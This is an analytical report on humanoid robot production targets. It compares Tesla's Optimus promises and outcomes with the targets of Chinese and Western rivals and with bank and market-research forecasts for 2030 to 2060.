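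Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* that Tesla also lowered its forecast for 2026 capital spending from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. The forecast covers the whole company, so the cut is weak evidence of a slowdown on Optimus.

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) adds that Tesla expects its next AI chip, which will go into Optimus, to enter production in the second quarter. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) points out that Musk had given the same date in October, and that he again did not say how many robots Tesla would make. Without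 that number, "at scale" could mean 1,000 a week or 20,000.

### Targets and outcomes since 2021

Musk has given dates for Optimus since he announced the project in August 2021. Some were firm predictions and others were hopes, but nearly all the dates for making large numbers of robots or having them do useful work have passed.

| Date of statement | Target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
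| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production in 2023, if possible | Missed by about three years |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Possible sales to others by the end of 2025 | Missed; now expected around the end of 2027 |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026, if possible | Missed |
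| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed; outside estimates run from a few hundred to almost 800 |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and about 50,000 in 2026 | First part missed; second almost certainly missed |
| April 2025 | Thousands at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025 | Missed; none doing useful work in January 2026 |
| April 2025 | 1 million a year within four or five years | Open until 2029–30 |
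| January 2026 | Third version unveiled by the end of March | Missed; postponed to mid-year |
| January 2026 | First production line running before the end of 2026 | Met, at low volume |
| April 2026 | Production from late July or August | Begun by 21 October |
| April 2026 | Useful outside Tesla in 2027 | Open; now expected around the end of the year |
| April 2026 | Production in Texas from about summer 2027 | Open |
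| October 2026 | About 20,000 a week after at least a year | Open |

Tesla gave different reasons for the failure of 2025. In April, Musk blamed Chinese export controls on the rare-earth materials in the robot's motors, Fortune reported. Milan Kovac, the head of the Optimus programme, left in June. By the autumn Tesla had delayed mass production, according to Longport (2025), and Musk was stressing how hard the hands were to design and make. Tesla still hasn't solved the hands a year later, so they probably mattered more than the export controls.

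Tesla's near-term targets have become more modest. In April 2025, Musk said he expected thousands of robots in Tesla's factories within the year, Teslarati reported. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he had warned of an "agonizingly slow" start. Hawkins (2026), in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, reported that the January goals were an unveiling and a working line rather than a number of robots. Tesla got the line working on schedule but held the unveiling months late.

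Tesla's target date for supplying Optimus to outside customers has slipped almost as fast as time has passed. In April 2024, it was about 20 months away. In April 2026, the goal was still "sometime next year", according to eWeek's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026). By October, the date was about 14 months away, only six months closer than it had been 30 months earlier. The next 30 months could go better now that a production line exists, but another year's delay would be consistent with Tesla's record.

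### The Model 3 precedent

Musk's defenders can point to the Model 3, which Tesla also promised too early but then made in large numbers. Tesla began production of the car in July 2017 and aimed for 5,000 a week by the end of that year. In the third quarter it built 260 cars instead of the planned 1,500 or so. The first big bottleneck was the assembly of battery modules in Nevada. Tesla had also automated its factories too heavily, which Musk admitted in April 2018 was a mistake. Workers removed some of the machinery and built an extra assembly line in a large tent.

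Tesla first made 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late, and didn't average that rate over a full quarter until the spring of 2019. It had also aimed to reach 10,000 a week during 2018, but that took about two more years, a second factory (in Shanghai) and a second model (the Model Y). In 2025, though, Tesla made 1,600,767 of the two models, or about 31,000 a week (Tesla 2026), so dismissing the Model 3 in late 2017 because of the missed targets would have been a bad mistake.

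The comparison suggests that Tesla can fix a production line, but the Model 3 was already a working car when production started, and hundreds of thousands of people had paid deposits for it. Optimus can't yet do the work that Tesla wants to sell it for, and Tesla has disclosed no orders. The main Optimus targets are years late because the design isn't finished, whereas the Model 3 was months late because Tesla struggled to make a finished design quickly.

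Tesla also wants to increase production faster than it did with the Model 3, which took a year to go from first production to 5,000 cars a week. Optimus would have to reach four times that rate in not much more than a year. A robot is far lighter than a car and needs no paint shop, which should help, but its small parts are newer and more numerous relative to its size.

Tesla could build far more capacity for Optimus than demand justifies, as it did with the Cybertruck. Electrek noted that the Cybertruck took more than a year to reach meaningful volume. Its production line can make more than 125,000 trucks a year, but in 2025 Tesla built only 53,900 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, a figure that includes every Cybertruck.

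### What 2027 could show

Tesla is clearly committed to robots. It has removed two car lines, installed most of a robot line and begun to use it. But the capacities of the planned lines are still design figures, and Tesla has published nothing that shows it can make even 1,000 robots a week. The fourth quarter of 2027 seems early for regular deliveries to outside customers, and Tesla probably won't reach 20,000 robots a week until well after that.

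Even with delays of that kind, Tesla could still meet Musk's 2025 prediction of a million robots a year within five years. Suppose it reaches 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2027 and then doubles output every six months, the recent pace of the whole industry. It would need a little over four doublings to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. That would take until early 2030, just within the five years. Reaching 20,000 a week by the end of 2028 instead would require doubling output about every 12 weeks.

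The simplest test is whether Tesla starts publishing robot production figures. Its quarterly production release in October (Tesla, 2026) gave figures for vehicles and battery storage but not for robots. A rate of 1,000 robots a week would appear as 13,000 a quarter, and 20,000 a week as 260,000. Tesla would need to report robots for the Academy separately from those for paying customers, because it could build 20,000 in 2027 without selling any. 易 notes that investors should not expect large sales that year.

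A figure in the blank capacity column would also be useful, though less so than actual output. Revenue from outside customers, with repeat orders, would show that the robots are worth buying. The most informative number might be the average hand's working life in hours. If Tesla can show that hands last thousands of hours on an ordinary factory job, it will have solved what Musk considers the main hardware obstacle.

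## What the other robot makers promise and how their targets have fared

Most of Tesla's rivals promise far fewer robots than Tesla, and the leading Chinese rivals already sell thousands of humanoids. Their targets are hard to compare because some makers announce how many robots a factory could build and others announce how many they hope to sell.

| Maker | Country | Number | Target date | What it counts | Stated |
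|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | 40,000–50,000 | 2026 | Sales (shipments) | July 2026 |
| Unitree | China | 10,000–20,000 | 2026 | Sales (shipments) | February 2026 |
| Unitree | China | 75,000 a year | After a two-year build | Capacity | 2026 |
| UBTECH | China | 10,000 a year or more | 2026 | Capacity | December 2025 |
| UBTECH with C&D | China | At least 10,000 in total | 2030 | Sales | October 2026 |
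| Xpeng | China | Over 1,000 a month | End of 2026 | Production | July 2026 |
| Xpeng | China | Tens of thousands | 2027 | Sales | November 2026 |
| Xpeng | China | 1 million | 2030 | Sales | November 2025 |
| Agile Robots | Germany | 1,000–2,000 | 2027 | Production | October 2026 |
| Figure | United States | 12,000 a year | None given | Capacity | March 2025 |
| 1X | United States | Up to 10,000 in total | 2030 | Possible sales | December 2025 |
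| Agility | United States | 10,000 a year | None given | Capacity | September 2023 |
| Apptronik | United States | None given | None given | Production by a contractor, Jabil | February 2025 |
| Hyundai with Boston Dynamics | South Korea and United States | 30,000 a year | 2028 | Capacity | January 2026 |

The stated factory capacities are the weakest of these promises. Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 robots in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, which is between 1 and 2 per cent of what the companies said their plants could make.

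Production capacity can also be cheap to build. Unitree's planned factory would make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 four-legged robots a year, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that Unitree has set aside 624 million yuan for it, or about 3,300 yuan (less than $500) for each robot of yearly capacity. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* describes the same output as a goal for the next five years, so the plant could run well below capacity for some time after it opens.

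OFweek's *Agibot rolls out its 10000th humanoid robot* puts UBTECH's planned capacity at "tens of thousands", but this may be a mistranslation. Chinese companies often count in units of 10,000, so 10,000 or a little more seems more likely.

Two of the sales figures depend on related companies. EQT, an investment firm with a stake in 1X, agreed to offer up to 10,000 of 1X's robots to companies that EQT owns. UBTECH set up a joint venture with C&D, a property and supply-chain company that plans to use the robots in its own businesses, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Even if UBTECH meets its goal of selling at least 10,000 robots, that amounts to about 2,500 a year.

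### The argument the makers share

Most makers expect each batch of robots to help pay for a larger batch. A maker sells its first robots at high prices to laboratories and showrooms, then spends the profit on moulds, test rigs and machines for making its own motors. This tooling lowers the cost of each robot, so the maker can charge less. Hotels and theme parks can then afford the robots, and their orders pay for more tooling. Meanwhile, the robots record what they see and do, and the maker uses the recordings to train software for harder jobs. Better software could then attract buyers whom lower prices alone would not.

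Unitree has come closest to showing that sales can pay for growth. It cut the average price of its humanoids by more than two thirds between 2023 and 2025 while its gross margin rose to nearly 60 per cent, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). That implies a gross profit of about 100,000 yuan per humanoid, so the gross profit on about 6,000 humanoids, slightly more than Unitree delivered in 2025, would cover the cost of the new factory.

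AgiBot relies more on data from working robots. Its co-founder Peng Zhihui told reporters in July that the company would not wait for a finished general-purpose robot brain. It sells what the technology can do at each stage and uses the data to improve it, as developers of self-driving cars have done, according to 证券时报's *智元携全系列产品、多个部署态场景参展WAIC*. Installation has also become faster with experience. AgiBot's first factory workstation took about four months to go live, and later copies took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*. Even at the faster pace, equipping 10,000 workstations in a year would require about 300 installation teams.

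Lower prices alone don't make robots useful. Laboratories buy humanoids to study them, so a price cut wins orders there even if the robot can't do a job. A factory has no reason to buy a robot that constantly needs human help, however cheap it is. According to the Shanghai government, Zhan Kun, AgiBot's head of supply chain, says the main obstacle is finding profitable uses, not manufacturing capacity.

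More robots don't necessarily mean more useful data either, because recordings of a dance routine are little help in teaching a robot to load a machine. Peng said in December 2025 that entertainment and guided tours were still the most common uses of AgiBot's robots (Qiao, *AgiBot's 5,000th Robot Rolls Off Production Line*).

### Cheap robots, factory robots and home subscriptions

Unitree sells cheap robots for research and display. Its G1 humanoid starts at 85,000 yuan and its smaller R1 Air at 29,900 yuan (about $4,400), according to Gasgoo. Research and education brought in 73.6 per cent of its humanoid revenue and industrial uses only about 9 per cent, eWeek reports. The company made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times. But the market for research and display robots is limited, and Unitree could sell them in impressive numbers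 for years without showing that a humanoid can replace a worker.

UBTECH, like Agility, Apptronik and Hyundai, has concentrated on more expensive robots for factories. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and humanoids brought in over 41 per cent of its revenue of 2 billion yuan, according to *China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026). That is roughly 760,000 yuan per robot, more than four times Unitree's average price, although the revenue may include services. Factory customers test robots for months before they commit, but a customer that finds them worthwhile could order hundreds and then buy more. UBTECH still had a net loss of 339 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 23 per cent less than a year earlier, while its revenue doubled, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026).

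In October 2025, 1X offered NEO, its humanoid for homes, for $20,000 or $499 a month. A subscription makes it easier for households to try the robot and gives 1X a reason to keep it working and improve its software. But 1X has to pay for each robot up front and needs about 40 months of fees to collect $20,000. If a customer cancels after a year, 1X has received about $6,000 and owns a used robot. A fleet of 10,000 subscribed robots would be worth $200 million at the sale price, so 1X would have to raise more capital each time it wanted to expand quickly.

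Other makers plan to sell home robots outright. By early July, UBTECH had 13,300 advance orders for its U1 companion robot, priced from about 120,000 to 990,000 yuan. It shipped about 3,200 humanoids of all models in the third quarter, so it could have filled at most a quarter of those orders by the end of September.

Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car maker, expects its Iron humanoid to cost about as much as an Xpeng car and to enter homes within one to two years (Kitson, 2026, *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027*). The first Irons will work as sales assistants in Xpeng's shops.

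### Targets that have come due

AgiBot has met both of its targets that have come due. In March 2025 it planned to make up to 5,000 humanoids that year (Tayyab, 2025, *China’s Agibot Races to Compete with Elon Musk’s Optimus in Robot Production*), and it shipped more than 5,100 (Xu, *AgiBot shipments top 5,100 in 2025*). It next aimed to reach 10,000 robots in total by the middle of 2026 (CnTechPost, 2026, *Agibot to soon hit 10,000 humanoid robot milestone*) and did so in March 2026.

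These totals include wheeled robots, which Unitree leaves out of its own count. AgiBot's first 5,000 robots included 1,412 from the G-Series, whose models have two arms on a wheeled base.

Unitree is likely to meet its target for 2026. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, aimed for 10,000 to 20,000 shipments, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree founder expects up to 20,000 humanoid robot shipments this year* (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, Unitree had shipped more than 11,000 by the end of September. Production figures also suggest that the target is within reach. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by 12 August, at most 11,500 of them in 2026. According to Gasgoo, the total of 11,000 that Unitree announced in June covered only the G1. Unitree therefore probably built more humanoids in early 2026 than the June figure suggested, which makes Counterpoint's count of over 7,000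 shipments in the first half more plausible.

Xpeng will probably miss its first production target. In July it expected to make more than 1,000 robots a month by the end of 2026, according to *Race against Tesla* (Ren, 2026). By late November it was planning to start large-scale production in January 2027. A delay of a month or two would matter little in itself, but Xpeng also hopes to sell only tens of thousands of robots in 2027, far fewer than its line could make. Kitson reports that the line can assemble one every 150 seconds, which would be about 210,000 a year if it never stopped.

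The goal of a million by 2030 is more plausible than it sounds if it means total sales rather than sales in one year. If Xpeng sold 30,000 robots in 2027 and nearly tripled its sales each year, its total would pass a million during 2030. Sales would have to double about every eight months, roughly as fast as the whole industry was growing in the third quarter of 2026. Xpeng would need to keep that up for three years, starting with a product it has not yet begun to sell.

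### AgiBot's 40,000 to 50,000

AgiBot's target for 2026 is much more ambitious than the ones it has met. The company expects its "total shipment" to reach 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government. The phrase could mean shipments during that year or all the robots AgiBot has ever shipped.

AgiBot announced its 5,000th robot on 8 December 2025 (AGIBOT, 2025) and its 10,000th on 30 March 2026 (AGIBOT, 2026). The 15,000th followed on 28 June, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). AgiBot delivered the 20,000th on 24 September, according to 钛媒体's *智元第20000台具身智能机器人A3 Ultra正式交付长隆集团*.

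| Robot | Date | Days since previous milestone | Average output per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000th | 8 December 2025 | – | – |
| 10,000th | 30 March 2026 | 112 | 45 |
| 15,000th | 28 June 2026 | 90 | 56 |
| 20,000th | 24 September 2026 | 88 | 57 |

AgiBot made 15,000 robots in the nine and a half months to late September. If its target of at least 40,000 means shipments during 2026, it still needed at least 25,000 more in the last quarter. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months, which leaves about 25,700. To ship that many, it would have to raise quarterly shipments to more than five times their third-quarter level.

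Even if the target is cumulative, AgiBot would still have to add 20,000 robots in the last 14 weeks of the year to reach 40,000, again more than it made in the previous nine months. If it kept making 57 a day, it would end the year with about 25,500 robots in total, some 20,000 of them built in 2026. Unless it has sharply increased output since September, AgiBot will miss the target on either reading.

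Peng made AgiBot's growth sound faster than it was. In July he defended the industry ministry's forecast of 100,000 humanoids by saying that AgiBot's capacity had tripled in six months, from 5,000 to 15,000, 证券时报 reports. Those figures match the total number of robots AgiBot had ever built, which can triple without any increase in the rate of production. AgiBot's daily output rose by about a quarter between the winter and the spring and then hardly changed.

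AgiBot's other statements don't fit the target well either. In April it set a revenue goal of 10 billion yuan for 2027, according to *China’s AgiBot Targets USD1.4 Billion of Revenue for 2027 on Ecosystem Push* (Hu, 2026). It earned nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on 9,700 shipments, or about 206,000 yuan per robot. At that rate, it would need to sell about 48,500 robots in 2027 to meet its revenue goal, roughly the number it was promising for 2026. In August, AGIBOT (2026) also publicised Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 robots worldwide for 2026. AgiBot's share of about 43 per cent would be some 22,000 robots.

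### Why makers aim high

A high target can help a maker even if the maker misses it. Investors had valued Figure at $39 billion by September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Unitree defends robot sales as rival claims market crown* (2026). That is about $260 million for each robot Figure shipped that year, so almost all of the value lies in robots it has yet to build. Xpeng's robotics division raised more than €821 million in August, a month after setting its production target. IT之家's *智元启动赴港上市流程，2025 年通用人形机器人出货量全球第一* (2026) reports that AgiBot began the process of listing in Hong Kong in July. AgiBot gave the 40,000 to 50,000 figure the same month, so it had a reason to sound confident, though the timing doesn't prove that it chose the number to please investors.

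Subsidies are a smaller incentive. Shanghai pays up to 30 per cent of a project's investment, with a limit of 50 million yuan, according to Jiemian News' *China's AgiBot; expands overseas; topping global humanoid robot shipments*. At the full rate, a project reaches the limit at about 167 million yuan, so planning a larger factory brings no more money from this scheme.

The best reason for a robot maker to announce a high target may be its effect on suppliers. A gear maker won't buy machines to produce parts for 50,000 robots if its customer expects to build 5,000. By announcing the larger number, the robot maker may secure the parts and prices it needs to reach it. Companies from the car industry and listed companies made up about 60 per cent of the new suppliers that AgiBot took on in 2025, and Zhan credits new suppliers with much of AgiBot's faster production. But if a robot maker misses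 its target, suppliers who believed it may be left with idle machines and distrust the next target.

Some makers are more cautious. Unitree's CEO, Wang, said in August that humanoids might still be years from a breakthrough like ChatGPT's (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company's shares had risen 460 per cent on their debut days earlier.

Outsiders have sometimes underestimated the makers. Unitree's deliveries in 2025 were about 30 per cent above Omdia's figure, according to Shen's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. AgiBot also built its 10,000th robot sooner than the market expected, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese startup Agibot reaches 10,000th robot production milestone* (2026). These cases give some reason to trust the makers' targets, especially those less than a year away. But Omdia published its figure after 2025 had ended, so it miscounted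 robots rather than misjudged future growth. Its error was also much smaller than the likely error in AgiBot's 2026 target, which is about twice what the company was on course to ship.

AgiBot may soon give outsiders better evidence. In October it introduced "Worken", a measure that combines the number of active robots, the hours they work autonomously and their efficiency, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026). AgiBot is testing the measure at Chimelong, Shangri-La hotels and a production line, but it released no results at the launch. A Hong Kong listing would also require the company to publish audited accounts.

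## Market analysts' projections to 2030, 2050 and 2060

Robot makers rarely give targets beyond 2030, but banks and market-research firms publish longer forecasts, and most expect growth to continue for decades. They reason that robots will get cheaper and more capable while many countries run short of workers. They expect employers who can't fill vacancies to buy first, larger orders to lower prices, and households to follow once robots can safely do many different chores.

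Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) gives the most detailed forecast. It projects shipments of 290,000 robots in 2027 and 10 million in 2035. It expects 300 million to be in use in 2040 and 3 billion in 2060, with 62 per cent of them in homes. In Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025), the analyst Adam Jonas expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s and much faster growth after that. Morgan Stanley forecasts just over 1 billion humanoids in use by 2050, with only 80 million of them in homes.

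Shrinking workforces explain only part of these totals. Population projections cited by Roland Berger show China's working-age population falling by 24 per cent between 2025 and 2050, from 987 million to 745 million. China and the European Union together would lose about 290 million people of working age. Replacing each of them with one robot would take less than a third of the billion robots Morgan Stanley projects. Over the same period, the working-age population is projected to grow by 4 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in India. Employers there would have to choose most robots for their price or quality rather than for a lack of workers.

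### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

Goldman Sachs sharply raised its forecasts in August 2026, according to 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. The bank expects warehouses to adopt humanoids first and car factories next. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) gives the most cautious forecast for 2035. The Deutsche Bank figures below come from GMT8 Press.

| Forecaster | Issued | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 | Scope |
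|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 50,000 | 446,000 | – | China, outside sales only |
| Smart Analytics Global | 2026 | 60,000 | 500,000 | – | World |
| Deutsche Bank | June 2026 | Nearly 50,000 | 700,500 | – | World |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 75,000 | 890,000 | 6.5 million | World |
| Omdia | 2026 | – | Over 1 million by the early 2030s | – | World |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 10 million | World |
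| Roland Berger | 2026 | – | 1–3 million | 10–30 million | World |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | Under 100,000 | – | Just over 700,000 | World |

All figures are in robots per year. Apart from Roland Berger's optimistic case, the highest worldwide forecast for 2030 is about two and a half times the lowest. For 2035, the highest is more than forty times the lowest, and Interact Analysis expects fewer robots that year than Goldman Sachs expects in 2030.

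Interact Analysis is cautious because current demand comes from small deployments, subsidies and partnerships rather than from customers who save money by using robots on a large scale, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*. Goldman Sachs partly agrees, expecting industrial and commercial trials to last from 2027 to 2029 and large-scale adoption to begin between 2030 and 2035, according to 东方财富网's *高盛：具身智能行业或在2030—2035年迎商业化拐点* (2026). Quinn reports in *“Physical AI” Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035* that Barclays projects a market of $40 billion to $200 billion in 2035. At $20,000 per robot, that would be 2 million to 10 million robots.

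### Long-range forecasts in the same unit

The forecasts for 2040 and later mostly give fleet sizes or market values. To compare them, the next table converts each fleet into yearly output, assuming a robot lasts eight years. The lower figure is for a fleet that has stopped growing and needs only replacements. The higher figure is for an industry still growing by 20 per cent a year, which must produce about 22 per cent of its fleet each year.

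The UBS figures come from Zhang's *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says* (2025), the Citi figures from the bank's own *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024), and the RBC figures from humanoid.guide's *RBC*. Morgan Stanley's revenue figure comes from *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025).

| Forecaster | Issued | Target year | Fleet | Market value | Yearly output needed |
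|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 2040 | 300 million | – | 38–65 million |
| UBS | June 2025 | 2050 | Over 300 million | $1.4–1.7 trillion | 38–65 million (UBS: 86 million) |
| Citi | November 2024 | 2050 | Almost 650 million | $7 trillion | 81–141 million |
| Morgan Stanley | April 2025 | 2050 | 1.01 billion | $4.7 trillion | 126–219 million |
| Roland Berger | 2026 | 2050 | – | Up to $4 trillion | 100–200 million (its own figure) |
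| RBC | March 2026 | 2050 | – | $9 trillion | – |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 2060 | 3 billion | – | 375–650 million |

Goldman Sachs's forecast stops at 2035. Deutsche Bank's extends to 2050, but its figure of 7 million a year is so far below the others that the press may have misreported it. At that figure, shipments would grow fourteenfold between 2026 and 2030 but only tenfold over the next twenty years.

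Citi has also forecast 4 billion "AI-robots" for 2050, but that total includes robots that clean, drive and deliver. Only about a sixth are humanoids.

UBS's own output figure is above the range in the table because UBS expects faster growth. *UBS examines opportunities from humanoid robots for the tech sector* (2025) projects that yearly demand will rise from 15,000 in 2025 to 86 million in 2050, doubling about every two years. Smooth growth at that pace would put shipments at only about 85,000 in 2030, a level the industry could pass in 2027.

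Bank of America's projected yearly shipments add up to about 29 million robots by the end of 2035. To have 300 million in use five years later, makers would have to raise output by about 63 per cent a year, to some 115 million in 2040, even if no robot wore out. But growth in the bank's projection slows to 43 per cent by 2035. If growth stayed at that rate, the fleet in 2040 would be below 200 million.

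Market values are harder to compare because they don't all measure the same thing. Dividing UBS's market value by its yearly demand gives $16,000 to $20,000 per robot, a plausible price. Citi's $7 trillion seems to be the value of the whole fleet in 2050, at about $11,000 per robot. It can hardly be one year's sales, because that would require a price of at least $50,000 per robot, and Citi expects prices to fall. The Edge Singapore reports Citi's 2035 figures as $209 billion and 13.3 million robots, or about $16,000 each.

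Morgan Stanley's summary contradicts itself about whether its $5 trillion figure includes repair and maintenance. RBC's $9 trillion is a "total addressable market", the revenue sellers could earn if every potential customer bought the product. Without a price per robot, that figure could represent 180 million robots at $50,000 each or 900 million at $10,000 each.

### Morgan Stanley's billion, step by step

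Figures that Morgan Stanley's analysts have given on different occasions are enough for a rough reconstruction of their forecast for 2050:

1. **Jobs.** Jonas puts the world's workforce at about 4 billion people, according to Maliarenko.
2. **Share that a robot could do.** Morgan Stanley's earlier model of the United States had robots affecting 40 per cent of employees, as Diamandis (2024), in *MetaTrend Robotics*, reports. Applied to the whole world, that is 1.6 billion jobs.
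3. **Adoption.** If employers use robots for 58 per cent of those jobs, 928 million jobs go to robots. The 58 per cent is not Morgan Stanley's number. It is the share that makes the result match the bank's 930 million robots at work.
4. **Robots per job.** One robot fills each job.
5. **Households.** Another 80 million robots work in homes, at most one per household.

The total is 1.01 billion. The weakest assumptions are adoption and robots per job. A robot that works two shifts could fill two jobs, while a slow one that often needs charging or repair might fill less than one. The next table varies both and leaves everything else unchanged.

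| Share of suitable jobs that go to robots | Half a robot per job | One robot per job | One and a half robots per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 240 million | 400 million | 560 million |
| 58 per cent | 544 million | 1.01 billion | 1.47 billion |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | 1.52 billion | 2.24 billion |

Changing these two assumptions alone moves the total from 240 million to 2.24 billion, a wider range than the banks' forecasts for 2050. Nobody can measure either assumption yet, because hardly any employer has used humanoids long enough to decide how many it needs.

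The 40 per cent figure is also doubtful outside rich countries. A robot that is cheaper than an American warehouse worker may be more expensive than an Indian one, although Morgan Stanley expects prices to fall to as little as $15,000 in poorer countries by 2050, compared with $50,000 in rich ones. It also expects robots in rich countries to cost about $150,000 in 2028, but some are already cheaper. 1X has offered its home robot for $20,000 since 2025. If a $20,000 robot turns out to do useful work, the adoption forecast is too low.

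Morgan Stanley and Bank of America differ mainly on household demand. Bank of America projects 3 billion robots in 2060, of which about 1.1 billion are outside homes, not many more than the 930 million Morgan Stanley expects outside homes in 2050. Bank of America puts the other 1.9 billion in homes, probably enough for more than half of the world's households. Morgan Stanley expects only 10 per cent of American households to have a robot by 2050, ranging from 3 per cent of those earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year to 33 per cent of those earning over $200,000.

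Morgan Stanley's household figures for China are inconsistent. It equates 3 per cent of Chinese households with about 4 million robots, but China has nearly 500 million households, so 3 per cent would be about 15 million.

### Why the forecasts for 2026 kept rising

Morgan Stanley first expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026. It doubled the forecast to 28,000 early in the year and raised it to 50,000 in June, according to *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (Global Times, 2026). Chinese makers passed the original figure within six months.

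Morgan Stanley gave three reasons for raising its shipment forecast in June: successful commercial tests, government support, and parts suppliers' reports that they were expanding. Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. The bank cites a 6.8 billion yuan order from State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, but only 500 of the 8,500 robots in it are humanoids, according to *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！大摩大幅上调中国人形机器人出货预测* (卜, 2026). The bank also expects small models such as Unitree's G1 to make up about 70 per cent of shipments in 2026, mainly for entertainment, data collection, government projects and customer service.

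When output doubles every six months, a forecast whose timing is off by half a year will be wrong by a factor of two. Morgan Stanley's revisions are about that size, so they mainly show that growth arrived sooner than the bank expected, rather than that it expects faster growth from now on. The bank also raised its 2030 forecast from 262,000 to 446,000, according to Popa (2026), in *China humanoid robot forecast doubles to 50,000*. But the implied growth between 2026 and 2030 stayed at about 75 per cent a year.

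In August, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of humanoid robot shipments in 2026 by about half, from 51,000 to 75,000, and more than tripled its forecast for 2030, from 256,000 to 890,000. The implied growth rate between those years rose from 50 to 86 per cent a year. The new main forecast is higher than the bank's optimistic case from early 2024, in which shipments reached 1 million in 2031 (Du and Isayama, 2024, *Humanoid Robot*).

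Goldman Sachs has also raised its 2035 forecast about eighteenfold in less than four years, to 6.5 million shipments in that year. Du and Isayama had earlier quadrupled the forecast to 1.4 million and compared that figure with possible demand from dangerous work and car manufacturing. If robots took over 5 to 15 per cent of those jobs, demand would be 1.1 million to 3.5 million robots. The new forecast is far above that range, so it must depend on other work, such as warehousing.

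Some recent forecasts for 2026 may instead be too high. By Counterpoint's count, makers had shipped about 38,000 humanoids by the end of September. To reach Goldman Sachs's forecast of 75,000, they would have to ship another 37,000 in the fourth quarter, more than twice the third quarter's total. To reach Bank of America's 90,000, they would have to ship another 52,000. UBS's forecast was too low. Early in 2026 it still expected demand of 30,000 for the year and 35,000 at best, Longport reported.

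Shipments in 2026 show how quickly factories can build today's robots and how many laboratories, theme parks and government projects want them. They provide little evidence about the 2050 totals, which depend on how many jobs robots can do and how many households want one.

### Copied figures and commercial interests

The same forecast can look like several when it is repeated. Springer Professional cites unnamed "forecasts" of a market worth over $5 trillion and a billion robots by 2050, along with a comparison to the revenue of the twenty largest carmakers, all of which match Morgan Stanley's forecast. RBC's $9 trillion forecast was in the news in March 2026, but FNArena (2025) had already reported it the previous December. Figures can also change when they are repeated. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies Bank of America's growth rate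 of 86 per cent to 2026–2030, but the bank gave it for 2025–2035.

The banks' forecasts differ too much for copying to explain them all. UBS expects 2 million humanoids in use in 2035, Morgan Stanley and Citi expect about 13 million, and Bank of America's shipment forecasts imply more than 20 million. But no bank can observe demand in 2050, so similar totals from two banks for that year would be only weak evidence that either is right.

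The banks also have money at stake. Goldman Sachs warns on the first page of its 2024 report that it does business with companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China in June, it also raised its price target for Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker of strain-wave reducers, from 269 to 464 yuan, according to *中国人形机器人商业化部署提速！* (卞, 2026).

In the analysts' defence, one bank started 2026 with a forecast of only 14,000, which it would not have done if it only wanted to promote robot shares. Bank of America also lists serious obstacles, including expensive repairs, short battery life, immature supply chains and AI that handles varied tasks poorly. Citi has become more cautious about the human shape, and its *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) warns that this shape may not suit many uses. This defence is strongest for forecasts of the next year or two,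 because clients can soon check them. It is weaker for forecasts of 2050, because the analysts who made them will probably have retired by then.

### What could separate the forecasts by 2030

Bank of America's projection has shipments reaching 500,000 in 2028 and 1.2 million in 2030. If makers ship fewer than 500,000 in 2030, every worldwide forecast for that year in the first table will have been too high, except perhaps Smart Analytics Global's. If they ship more than 700,000 that year, they will have already passed Interact Analysis's forecast for 2035.

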